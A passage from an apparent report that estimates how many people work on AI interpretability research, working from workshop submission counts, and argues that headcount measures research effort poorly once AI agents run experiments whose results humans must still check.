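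The low estimate leaves out Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers and almost all university groups. The high estimate uses the largest correction that McAleese's reader suggested. The actual number is probably between 200 and 300. Assuming growth of 45% a year instead of 21% would raise the high estimate to about 470, but would correct for missing organizations twice.

A broad definition includes everyone who did some interpretability research during the year, as the workshop understands the term. It measures people instead of FTEs. The workshop's organizers rejected 59 of the 801 papers submitted in 2026 before review, mostly for incomprehensible abstracts or invented references, which leaves 742. The number of people behind them is

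people = papers × authors per paper / papers per author

With an average of three authors per paper and two papers per author, this gives about 1,100 people. With four authors per paper and 1.25 papers per author, it gives about 2,400. Most of the width of this range comes from these assumed averages. The count may include authors who contributed only a few hours, and it omits researchers who never submit to this workshop.

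If the average person in the broad group spent a quarter of the year on interpretability, the group would equal 280 to 590 FTEs. This is higher than the narrow range because the broad group also includes students and people whose main work is something else. Neither range includes the staff of explainable AI companies such as Fiddler, unless they also study models' internals.

### Headcount when AI agents do the research

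AI agents make all of these figures a less reliable measure of research effort. Tan (2025), in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, calls the field "a dream problem for research agents". The experiments run entirely on computers, and an agent can test a causal claim by changing the network. An early example of automated work is Transluce's set of descriptions of Llama's neurons, which would have taken years to write by hand. A count of Transluce's staff does not reflect that work.

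The number of experiments can therefore grow much faster than the number of researchers, but someone still has to decide which results to believe. According to Tan, this became the bottleneck in 2025. Tan's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when repeated, and whether its findings hold more generally. If agents let a researcher run ten times as many experiments but the researcher can check only twice as many, the number of results people can rely on at most doubles, unless a system like Tan's does some of the checking.

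The workshop's organizers, Arditi and colleagues, ran into this limit in 2026. Although they specialize in the field, they often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. Headcount is still a reasonable guide to how much research experts can check, but a poor guide to how much agents produce. To compare effort across years, researchers would also need to know how much computing the agents used and how many hours people spent checking the agents' work.
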